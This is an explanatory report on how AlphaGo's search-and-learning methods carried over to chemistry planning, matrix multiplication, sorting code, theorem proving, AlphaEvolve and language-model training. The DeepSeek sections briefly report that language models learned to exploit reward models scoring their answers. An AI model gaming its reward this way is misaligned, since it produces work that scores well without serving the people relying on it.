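Google says reinforcement learning reached a production chip in August 2020, four years and five months after the Lee Sedol match and four months after the preprint. Forecasters can use that as the date of first production use if they note that it comes from the developer. The growing number of layouts suggests that Google's engineers found the method useful. It doesn't show that AlphaChip outperformed what annealing or a good commercial tool would have done on the same blocks, and the public tests mostly suggest otherwise. Google could do a lot to settle the question by releasing one TPU block, even an old one, for both sides to lay out.

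## Where did the full method work on algorithms, proofs and chemistry?

Google's chip designers turned layout into a game but left out the tree search. Other teams kept the search, mostly on problems where trying a step takes only computing time. They rewrote each problem as a single-player game.

| Program | Position | Move | How the player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis planner (2017) | Molecules that still have to be made | Undo one chemical reaction | Every remaining molecule is one a chemist can buy |
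| AlphaTensor (2022) | A table of numbers | Subtract a simple piece, which stands for one multiplication | The table contains only zeros |
| AlphaDev (2023) | A program written so far | Add one instruction | The program is correct and fast |
| AlphaProof (2024) | Statements that still need proof | Take one step of a proof | A proof checker accepts the whole proof |

A university group built the synthesis planner within a year of the match in Seoul. DeepMind built the other three, the first of which came out more than six years after the match.

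### Planning how to make a molecule

Chemists usually work backwards when they plan how to make a new molecule. They look for simpler molecules that could react to form it, then for ways to make those, and stop when they can buy all the starting ingredients. A plan rarely has more than 20 steps, but tens of thousands of reaction rules may apply to any one molecule.

*Towards "AlphaChem"* (2017) applied neural networks and tree search to this task in February, 11 months after the match. Segler, Preuss and Waller gave a fuller account that August in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (2017). They trained a network on 12.4 million published reactions to predict how chemists would make a given molecule. It chooses among about 300,000 reaction rules, and the search considers only its top 50 suggestions. Another network throws out reactions that probably wouldn't work. Chemists seldom publish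 their failures, so the team generated 100 million failed reactions to train this second network.

To judge a position, the search uses a smaller, faster network to play on to the end and checks whether it reaches molecules that are for sale. The 2016 AlphaGo used rollouts in much the same way. Segler and colleagues left out a value network because a chemist can change the list of available ingredients at any time, which may make a hopeless position easy.

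The researchers couldn't use self-play either, because finding out whether a new reaction works takes an experiment, or a quantum-mechanical calculation that usually takes even longer. The networks learned only from published reactions, not from what the search found. The system therefore falls short of full transfer as defined here, and resembles the 2016 AlphaGo without its reinforcement learning. But the researchers say AlphaGo inspired the design, so its origin is clearer than in most of the other cases.

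The team trained the networks on reactions from before 2015 and tested the program on 497 molecules that chemists first reported later. The table gives the share of those molecules for which each method found a complete route.

| Method | Within 5 seconds | Within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with the networks | Over 80% | 92% |
| Simpler search with the main network | 40% | 71% |
| Simpler search with a hand-written score | 0% | 4% |

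With up to 15 minutes per molecule, tree search solved 95% of the molecules, and the simpler search with the main network solved 84%. Search with the hand-written score solved about half (the paper gives both 46% and 56%). So most of the improvement over the older method came from the network, while tree search added a smaller gain and was much faster.

Chemists had long complained that such programs suggested absurd steps. In a blind test of this program, 45 graduate-level chemists in China and Germany compared pairs of routes to nine molecules. They chose the program's route over the published one 57% of the time, which was not a significant difference. They preferred the program's routes to those of the older method 68% of the time. *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI*, published in *Nature* in 2018, says in its abstract that the program's routes were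 "equivalent" to published ones on average. That description is fair, although the chemists judged the routes only on paper. The program still couldn't plan the synthesis of natural products, which are often very complex.

Industry took up the approach within a few years. Elsevier, which owns the database the team had used, built it into a commercial product. The *Reaxys Predictive Retrosynthesis* release notes for April 2025 describe an update that added about half a million reactions. At the drug company AstraZeneca, Genheden, Thakkar and colleagues released *AiZynthFinder* (2020), an open-source program that also combines tree search with a neural network. *AiZynthFinder 4.0* (Saigiridharan, Hassen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company's chemists use the program daily and that it runs automatically on every compound they design. The paper's title mentions three years of industrial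 use, which would put the start about five years after the Go match.

In AstraZeneca's own test, the program found a route for 80% of about 65,000 compounds that the company's chemists had designed. It found routes for only 10% of a public collection of computer-generated molecules, many of which may be impossible to make. Saigiridharan and colleagues say that it still can't score routes accurately enough to recommend one, so chemists use it more as a source of ideas. Blackshaw, Davies and colleagues (2025) cut the search time for 1,500 large molecules by up to half in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Tree Search for Retrosynthesis*.

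### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, above all when they run neural networks. Suppose that one 2-by-2 matrix holds a₁ and a₂ in its top row and a₃ and a₄ below, and that the b's and c's are laid out in the same way. The top left entry of the product is

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃

Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight altogether. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Four of his seven products are

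- m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
- m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)
- m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄
- m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

and c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇. Multiplying this out leaves a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, because everything else cancels. The other three entries reuse some of these products and need only three new ones. Strassen's method takes more additions, but the a's and b's can themselves be large matrices, and multiplying those costs far more than adding them.

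Finding such a method is the same as reducing a three-dimensional table to zeros. For 2-by-2 matrices, the table has four cells along each side, with one side for the a's, one for the b's and one for the c's. A cell holds 1 if its a times its b is one of the products added to get its c, and 0 otherwise, so eight of the 64 cells hold a 1. Each multiplication subtracts a simple piece from the table, and a set of multiplications is a correct method if it leaves only zeros.

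The ordinary method removes one 1 at a time and takes eight moves. Strassen's method uses m₁ in both c₁ and c₄, so subtracting it changes eight cells at once. Two go from 1 to 0, but six go from 0 to −1, which leaves 12 cells to clear instead of eight. Looking ahead is useful here because a player who judged moves by how empty they left the table would reject this one, even though it can start a seven-move solution.

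*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, which was built to play this game using AlphaZero's loop of search and training. AlphaTensor loses one point per move, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores best. Most matrix sizes allow more than a trillion possible moves, so the search considers only a sample suggested by the network.

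AlphaTensor also learned from five million examples that the researchers made by working backwards. Emptying a table is hard, but adding up randomly chosen pieces produces a table whose solution is already known. Training on these examples and on AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than training on either alone. A single network learned every matrix size up to 5 by 5, and practice on one size helped with others.

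AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where using Strassen's method twice takes 49. This was the first improvement for that size in about 50 years, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the multiplications needed for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76. The team combined AlphaTensor's methods to improve the records for more than 70 larger sizes. The researchers also saw a pattern in its solutions for one special type of matrix, which they turned into a method for every size and proved correct. That method needs about half as many multiplications as earlier ones.

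Two months later, *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) matched the lowest known number of multiplications for every size up to 5 by 5 and beat it in four cases, without a neural network. The program starts from a correct method and keeps rewriting pairs of multiplications at random without changing the answer. Occasionally, a rewrite makes one multiplication unnecessary.

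Their 95-step method for 5-by-5 matrices started from one of AlphaTensor's solutions. When they started from the ordinary method, they got no lower than 97. *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (2023) then reached 94 from the ordinary method, using a single processor thread. AlphaTensor had trained for a week on 64 cores of Google's chips, with 1,600 copies of the program playing games. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) points out that Fawzi and colleagues didn't report how long the trained program then had to run, so the total computing time is unknown. AlphaTensor broke the old records first, but a method that used far less computation could clearly have broken some of them too.

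Using fewer multiplications doesn't always save time on a chip. The researchers therefore trained another version with a reward for measured speed, and it found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on an Nvidia processor and on one of Google's. Methods tuned for one chip did less well on the other. The paper came out six years and seven months after the Go match. It reports these results as tests and doesn't mention use in a product.

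### Shorter sorting routines

Sorting a long list usually involves sorting many very short ones, so computers run the routines for three, four or five items extremely often. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, an extension of AlphaZero used to look for better routines. AlphaDev writes in assembly, the very simple instructions that a processor follows, such as "copy this value" or "compare these two". Each move in the game adds an instruction. The game then runs the program on test lists and rewards AlphaDev for correct output and for making the program short or fast.

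AlphaDev's code sorted three items in 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version. It sorted five items in 42 instructions instead of 46, but only matched the human version for four items, at 28. One saving comes near the end of the routine for three items, where an earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C. The usual code still works out the smallest of A, B and C, while AlphaDev's works out the smaller of A and B, which has to be the same number. The researchers also checked by brute force, in just over three days, that no correct program for three items has fewer than 17 instructions.

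DeepMind translated the routines into C++ and submitted them to libc++, a standard library that several million people and organisations use. The maintainers accepted them, making the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. The new code sorted lists of five items up to 70% faster, but lists of more than 250,000 items only about 1.7% faster.

The submitted version for five items saved three instructions out of 46, which could hardly produce a 70% gain on its own. Mankowitz and colleagues credit part of the gain to the code having no branches, the points where a processor has to choose what to run next. The human routines they compared AlphaDev with had no branches either, so an engineer could probably have gotten much of that improvement without AlphaDev.

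The team also tested a simpler method, stochastic search, which makes random changes to a program and mostly keeps the ones that help. Starting from nothing, it failed to find the best routines. Starting from a good human routine, it matched AlphaDev for three, four and five items and used less computing. AlphaDev did better on routines that accept lists of different lengths. Those routines need branches, which make a program's length a poor guide to its speed. Stochastic search could only aim for short programs, because timing every change would have taken too long, whereas AlphaDev's network learned to predict the running time.

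Tree search and a neural network were therefore unnecessary for the fixed-length routines that went into the library, at least for anyone who already had a good routine. A month after the AlphaDev paper, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presented a plain C++ routine for sorting three items. AlphaDev's version took about 6% longer in a benchmark run, after subtracting the test's overhead. One run on one compiler is weak evidence, but such a small difference suggests AlphaDev's routine wasn't far ahead of what a good programmer could write.

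### Proving theorems with a referee

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics, and Lean checks every step, so a finished proof is certain to be valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean the way AlphaZero used the rules of chess. A position consists of what has been proved so far and what remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic.

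The network has the usual two outputs, one suggesting tactics and one estimating how many steps remain. The search had to change because a tactic can split a goal into several smaller ones that must all be proved, whereas a chess player needs only one good move at each turn. AlphaProof scores such a position by the part estimated to need the most steps, which favors splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

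AlphaProof started from a trained language model rather than from random play. The model has three billion parameters and trained first on a large body of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs by people. AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on, since mathematics has no single starting position like the empty Go board. People had written very few problems in Lean, so the team used a version of Gemini to translate about a million from ordinary language, which produced around 80 million Lean statements.

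Many of these were presumably mistranslated, but AlphaProof could still practice on them. It tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean checked the result. The main training used about as much computing as 4,000 of Google's chips provide in 20 days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after seeing the question. It generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and practises on them with the same loop of search and learning. The table shows how extra computing helped on past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

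| Average computing per problem | Solved |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip, search only | 33% |
| 12 chip-hours, search only | 44% |
| 50 chip-days, with training on variants | 54% |
| 500 chip-days, with training on variants | 58% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, and it had also done much worse on past combinatorics problems than on algebra or number theory.

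Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Each solution then took two to three days of extra training, while the students had nine hours for all six problems.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof's result on 25 July 2024, eight years and four months after the Go match. This is a clear case of full transfer. The search algorithm had been public since 2017, but AlphaProof also needed one language model that could write Lean tactics and another that could translate a million problems, and no language models that good existed in 2017.

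AlphaProof has had little direct use outside DeepMind. Hubert and colleagues say most academic groups couldn't afford the training, and that it works with a fixed library of concepts, whereas research often needs new ones. Others have built systems on the same idea. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, which combines tree search in Lean with informal reasoning. Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, and general language models reached that level the same summer. Aristotle is publicly available and has written Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

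### AlphaEvolve drops the tree

In May 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs by a different method. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores each attempt. If the task is to plan delivery routes, for example, the evaluator might add up the kilometres. A language model changes some of the best programs so far, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best go into the next round.

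AlphaEvolve kept the automatic scoring that AlphaTensor and AlphaDev relied on, but replaced tree search with evolutionary selection. It also improves a collection of programs instead of training a network on the results. It therefore counts as organisational transfer under the grades used here. Four researchers, including Balog, worked on both AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve improved on AlphaTensor's result for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices. AlphaTensor got below 49 multiplications only in arithmetic modulo 2, but AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for ordinary numbers, although some of its steps use complex numbers. Other researchers again caught up quickly. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) cites a 48-multiplication method without complex numbers that Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic posted the following month. By October, *CodeEvolve* (2025),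 an open-source system of the same kind, had matched or beaten AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, it said that Google had already been using the system's algorithms in its data centres, hardware and software over the previous year. One of them schedules jobs in the data centres and, according to Google Cloud, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

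A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described it as a core part of the company's infrastructure and gave more examples:

- Google built one of its circuit designs into the next generation of its AI chips.
- It reduced the extra data that Spanner, Google's large database system, writes to storage by 20%.
- In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months.
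- The logistics company FM Logistic used it to make routes 10.4% more efficient, which saves over 15,000 kilometres a year.

These figures come from Google and its customers, and most are larger than the gains from AlphaDev on long lists or MuZero on YouTube. They are also a selection of the best results, and Google doesn't say how many attempts failed.

The two-day figure for the cache rules probably excludes a lot of preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out what to ask for and how to score it. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing what the program produced.

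## Did language models inherit the methods of the game programs?

A language model is a neural network that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and repeating. AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve and chatbots all depend on such models.

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning after training them on text. Reinforcement learning has roots in games, though more in Atari than in Go, and the published methods for language models don't use tree search. Language models also do better with more computation per answer, as Go programs do with more per move, but they use the extra computation differently.

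### Learning from people's preferences

The rules of Go determine who won, but nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer helpful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people which of two attempts at a task they preferred and trained a network to predict their choices. The network's predictions then served as the reward.

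The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, tried this on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked one. If the network gives the clips total rewards of r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two clips have rewards of 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that a person picks the first is 73%. If the person picks the second, training lowers the first clip's reward and raises the second's. Elo ratings work the same way, and a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

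People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a handwritten reward.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" came out in June 2017, four months before AlphaGo Zero, and used model-free reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues cited AlphaGo as a success that had depended on a clearly specified reward, a limitation they wanted to remove.

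OpenAI later applied the technique to its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
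3. Reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 prompts.

The result was InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original 85% of the time. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The training also made the model worse at some standard language tests, so the team added ordinary text prediction to the training to limit the decline.

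InstructGPT came out in March 2022, six years after the Lee Sedol match. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in much the same way, followed that November. Both inherited only part of their methods from game-playing AI. OpenAI traces that part, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to work on Atari games and simulated robots, so a forecaster would be wrong to count either model as a product of AlphaGo.

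### Learning from answers that a program can check

A language model can learn to write answers that get high scores from a reward model but that people don't like. This is less of a problem in mathematics and programming, where a simple program can compare the final answer with the right one or run the code on test cases.

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school math contest, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 9%. OpenAI said little about how the training worked.

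Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In training, its first version, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each problem. A program rewarded answers that were correct and in the right format. The training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Comparing answers within a group replaces the value network that many other methods train, so R1-Zero lacked even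 that part of AlphaGo.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had shown it examples of how to reason, but its answers grew much longer, and it began writing "wait" and going back over earlier steps. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the researchers described a similar change. They had spent a long time discussing how to get a model to notice its mistakes and try another approach, and the model started doing so when they let it reason for longer.

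The name R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves. But R1-Zero started from a language model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In this respect it is closer to the AlphaGo of 2016, which imitated human players before it learned by trial and error. The starting model also had to be capable enough. DeepSeek had first tried the same training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on the AIME, while models with 32 billion or more did.

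Noam Brown, who built poker programs before he worked on o1, told Sequoia Capital that many researchers came to see AlphaGo's use of human games as an impurity. He said this was partly why they overlooked the approach behind GPT. If he is right, AlphaZero's success at learning from scratch drew attention away from the approach that eventually worked for language.

DeepSeek trained the finished R1 in several stages, which included supervised learning and a reward model for general questions. The final stage had 1,700 steps, and the company used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 because the model might start exploiting it with more.

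R1 is a partial transfer and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, so is o1. o1 appeared eight and a half years after the Go match, but it depended on more than the algorithms. According to the notes to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview with Brown, this kind of reasoning could only have emerged after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

### Spending more computing on each answer

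AlphaGo relied heavily on its search, which took about 30 seconds a move. Brown told Sequoia Capital that people had paid too little attention to this reliance at the time.

Brown's interest in the subject goes back to poker. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, Brown (2026) recalls that the annual contest between poker programs had become a race to build bigger models, yet his team's program still lost to four professionals in 2015. He saw the same trend in language models. In a February 2023 interview with Imbue, when he worked at Meta, he pointed out that researchers were using more and more computing for training while the amount used for each answer stayed fixed. According to his lecture, a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a cent.

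AlphaGo's way of using extra thinking time didn't suit poker, where players can't see each other's cards, and programs for other games needed their own methods. Brown considers o1 more general because it reasons in ordinary text, so the same procedure can work on a proof, a program or a question about chemistry. By his account, the poker work contributed the conviction that extra thinking time was worthwhile, which is a weaker link than a shared algorithm.

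### An exchange rate from a board game

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured the value of thinking time using a small version of AlphaZero. Jones chose Hex, a game with simple rules in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A researcher can make Hex harder by enlarging the board.

Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. He saved copies during training and played them against each other, 1,024 games per pair. To set the scale, he also played the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 by 9. All the training took only about 500 hours on gaming graphics cards.

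Playing strength rose smoothly with training. A player with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two games in three. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well.

Then, at the suggestion of Jared Kaplan, who had measured how language models improve with scale, Jones varied the amount of search during play on the largest board. He found that ten times as much training computing could replace about fifteen times as much playing computing, or roughly

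playing computing ∝ 1 / (training computing)^1.18

In an invented example, a player needs 450 units of computing per move to reach a certain strength. With ten times the training it needs 30 units, and with a hundred times it needs 2. More training can replace search only until the player no longer searches at all.

Because the rate relates multiples rather than amounts, a tenfold increase in training can take far more compute than a fifteenfold increase in search for a single move. Extra search is therefore usually the better choice for someone who wants only a few very good moves. Jones was surprised that training and search were so easy to exchange. His explanation was that search deals with only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up.

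Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, credits Jones with more or less anticipating reasoning models. OpenAI's results for o1 have the same general form as his. Its accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly with the logarithm of the computing used, both for reinforcement learning and for working on each problem. But OpenAI published no exchange rate between training and answer-time computing to compare with Jones's. The notes to Brown's interview with Latent Space equate one unit of computing at answer time with a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, but this claim is looser and concerns model size rather than training.

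The evidence from other games is also incomplete. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work showing similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only Jones for the trade-off between training and playing.

The trade fails for language models that haven't learned to use the extra computing. A simple way to use more computing is to have a model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. The table shows how this affected AIME scores.

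| Model | One answer | Most common of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 13% |
| o1 | 74% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 87% |

GPT-4o gained little from 64 attempts per problem. On a larger set of contest problems, it solved 25% with one attempt and barely more with 16, even though the 16 attempts used more tokens in total than one attempt by R1. R1 solved 62%. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that separate attempts can't build on each other, while a model can correct its mistakes within a long chain of reasoning. Jones's networks had learned from games that used tree search, so they were already suited to the extra computing he gave them. His result is therefore no reason to expect a model without such training to improve just by running longer.

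### Why tree search didn't carry over easily

DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero's method, but it failed, and the company explained why in its paper. The team had the model divide its answers into marked steps and ran a Monte Carlo tree search over them, guided by a value network. They then trained both the model and the value network on the answers the search found, and repeated the cycle.

Text has too many possible continuations for a search to try them all. On an empty Go board, two moves allow about 130,000 sequences. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two tokens allow 10 billion. A good network can rule out nearly all of these, as AlphaGo's did with moves, but many sensible ways of continuing a sentence remain. DeepSeek limited how many continuations its search could try from each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on answers that were better only than similar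 ones.

Eric Jang, the researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AlphaGo's rule for choosing which branch to explore also fails for language. The rule depends on how often the search has visited each move, and a search over language will probably never visit the same continuation twice. In Go, 15 simulations might visit one move 10 times, another 4 times and a third once. In language, they might produce 15 different sentences with one visit each, so the counts would not help the search choose between them.

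DeepSeek also had difficulty with the value network. The result of a Go game shows whether an earlier estimate was right, but half an argument is much harder to score because it might be correct so far and lead nowhere, or contain a mistake that the next paragraph will fix. Jang suspects that AlphaGo's selection rule would favour obvious thoughts that are true but don't solve the problem.

The company had similar trouble with a reward model that scored each step of the reasoning. Steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the language model learned to exploit the reward model.

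DeepSeek found that tree search improved a language model's answers when paired with a value network that was already trained, but it couldn't get AlphaGo Zero's loop between search and training to work at scale. AlphaProof did get that loop to work, but it used Lean, which defines the steps and checks the proofs.

### One result for a whole answer

The loop matters because it affects how much a program learns from each attempt. Jang imagines two equally good Go programs that play 100 games of about 300 moves each. One wins 51 games, and the extra win comes from a single move that was better than its usual choice. A program that learns by copying the winner's moves would have thousands of examples but could improve from only one of them.

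AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because its search gave the network a useful target for nearly every move, even in games it lost.

Most reinforcement learning for language models is closer to copying the winner. R1-Zero's answers could run to 32,768 tokens, and later twice that, with one result at the end. In the example of the 16 answers, each correct one had an advantage of 1.73. That figure applies to the whole answer, including any wrong turns the model later corrected. Patel quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described this as "sucking supervision through a straw".

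The method can still work with enough attempts, as Jang acknowledged, because the useless parts average out. R1-Zero learned from 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all.

Reasoning models can try one approach, abandon it and try another, and this behavior can reasonably be described as search without a separate search program. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside analysis, argues that o1 learned to search implicitly through its chain of thought. But nothing in DeepSeek's recipe keeps a tree of alternatives or trains the model to match the results of a search at each step, so the transfer is still partial under the grades used here.

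Jang thinks "the jury is still out" on tree search for language. He said Google researchers had tried tree structures for reasoning in 2023 or 2024, and he expects others to return to looking ahead in some form. He considers mathematics a better candidate than a business negotiation because in mathematics it is easier to back up and see which paths look promising.

### A Go program for a few thousand dollars

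Jang's own project shows how cheap it has become to apply AlphaGo's method to Go, the game it was made for. Of about $10,000 in donated computing, he spent around $4,000 on exploratory work, $3,000 on the final training run, and some of the rest on putting the program online. He had AI write much of the code and run experiments. Jang reports in *AutoGo*, the project's code page, that his best network wins 77% of its games against a recent version of KataGo.

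That price doesn't cover learning Go from nothing. The program he put online had trained against KataGo, whereas AlphaGo Zero's makers had no strong opponent to train it against. When he spoke to the podcast in May 2026, he was still checking whether he could do the same from scratch. He said that being first always takes far more computing than catching up.

Jang had hoped to use scaling laws like Jones's to plan the training, but found that he needed a working program first. Training on bad data had given him neat but uninformative curves. On his code page, he reports early signs that the program improves with more computing power in both training and play, as reasoning models do.

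### What Google says about Gemini

Google DeepMind claims a closer connection between AlphaGo and its language models. Hassabis says AlphaGo inspired the approach behind Gemini's gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. That version of Gemini used Deep Think, a mode in which it reasons for longer before answering. Hassabis also credits AlphaGo with the "search and reasoning principles" in Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which several AI agents debate scientific ideas.

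Although outsiders can check the medal, Hassabis's essay doesn't include enough detail for them to check the method. He doesn't say whether Deep Think builds a tree, uses a value network or learns from the results of its own searches, any of which would make the link to AlphaGo much stronger. A group of agents that argue about hypotheses might share nothing with AlphaGo except that they consider several possibilities. Hassabis also expects "AlphaGo's search and planning techniques" to be critical for future general AI, which suggests he thinks the work of combining them with Gemini is unfinished.

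He could well be right about Deep Think. Google employs many of the people who built the game programs, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods private. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's full chain of thought. But without technical details, a forecaster should record Deep Think's fidelity to the game programs' methods as unknown. Whether newer models learned through self-play is also unknown. Jang's code page describes self-play as "top-of-mind for frontier labs", but that interest isn't evidence that any released model was trained with it.

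By December 2026 AI had moved well beyond school contests and settled several famous open problems, and a computer had checked some of the proofs. Such a check doesn't show whether the model found the proof by tree search, a long chain of reasoning or a mixture of the two.

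## What came of the other famous game victories?

Programs other than AlphaGo and its descendants matched or beat top players at backgammon, chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* before 2016, and at poker and several complicated strategy games afterwards. Their makers also expected the methods to work on practical problems, but much less came of most of them, as far as is publicly known.

### Backgammon and the first studies in industry

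In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon through self-play, starting from random moves. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains that the network estimates who will win from each position and then corrects itself using its own next estimate. After each move, its parameters change by

α · (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

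Here Yₜ is the estimate for the current position and Yₜ₊₁ the estimate one move later. The sum runs over all the positions so far, and ∇Yₖ is the change in parameters that would raise the estimate for position k fastest. The constant α sets the size of the step, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. If λ is 0.5 and the network's estimate of White's chance of winning falls from 60% to 50% after one move, training lowers the 60% estimate. It applies half as strong a correction to the previous position and a quarter as strong a correction to the one before it. At the end of the game, the real result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

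After 200,000 games, a version of Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon that saw only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program trained on experts' games. Adding some hand-designed descriptions of the board made it far stronger than any previous program. In 1991 it lost to three leading players by 13 points over 51 games. A later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Its analysis led experts to change how they played several opening rolls.

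Tesauro suggested robot control and financial trading as further uses. He warned that a program learning to trade might have only a fixed amount of past data, so it couldn't practise without limit. He recommended starting with problems that a computer could simulate almost completely, as three well-known studies soon did.

In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Crites and Barto cited TD-Gammon and applied reinforcement learning to lifts. They simulated a ten-storey building with four lifts during the afternoon rush to the lobby. The program practised for 60,000 simulated hours, which took four days on a workstation. It didn't look ahead, because passengers could arrive at any moment, so the possible futures were endless. The table compares it with a simple set of rules similar to those in many real lifts, and with a planner that searched through possible assignments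 but would have been hard to run in real time.

| Controller | Average wait, downward traffic only | Waits over a minute | Average wait, some upward traffic | Waits over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 21.4 seconds | 1.12% | 27.3 seconds | 9.24% |
| Planner | 16.0 seconds | 0.11% | 17.9 seconds | 0.50% |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.7 seconds | 0.07% | 16.9 seconds | 1.40% |

The learned controller had trained only on downward traffic. With some upward traffic added, it still had the shortest average wait, but it left more people waiting over a minute than the planner did.

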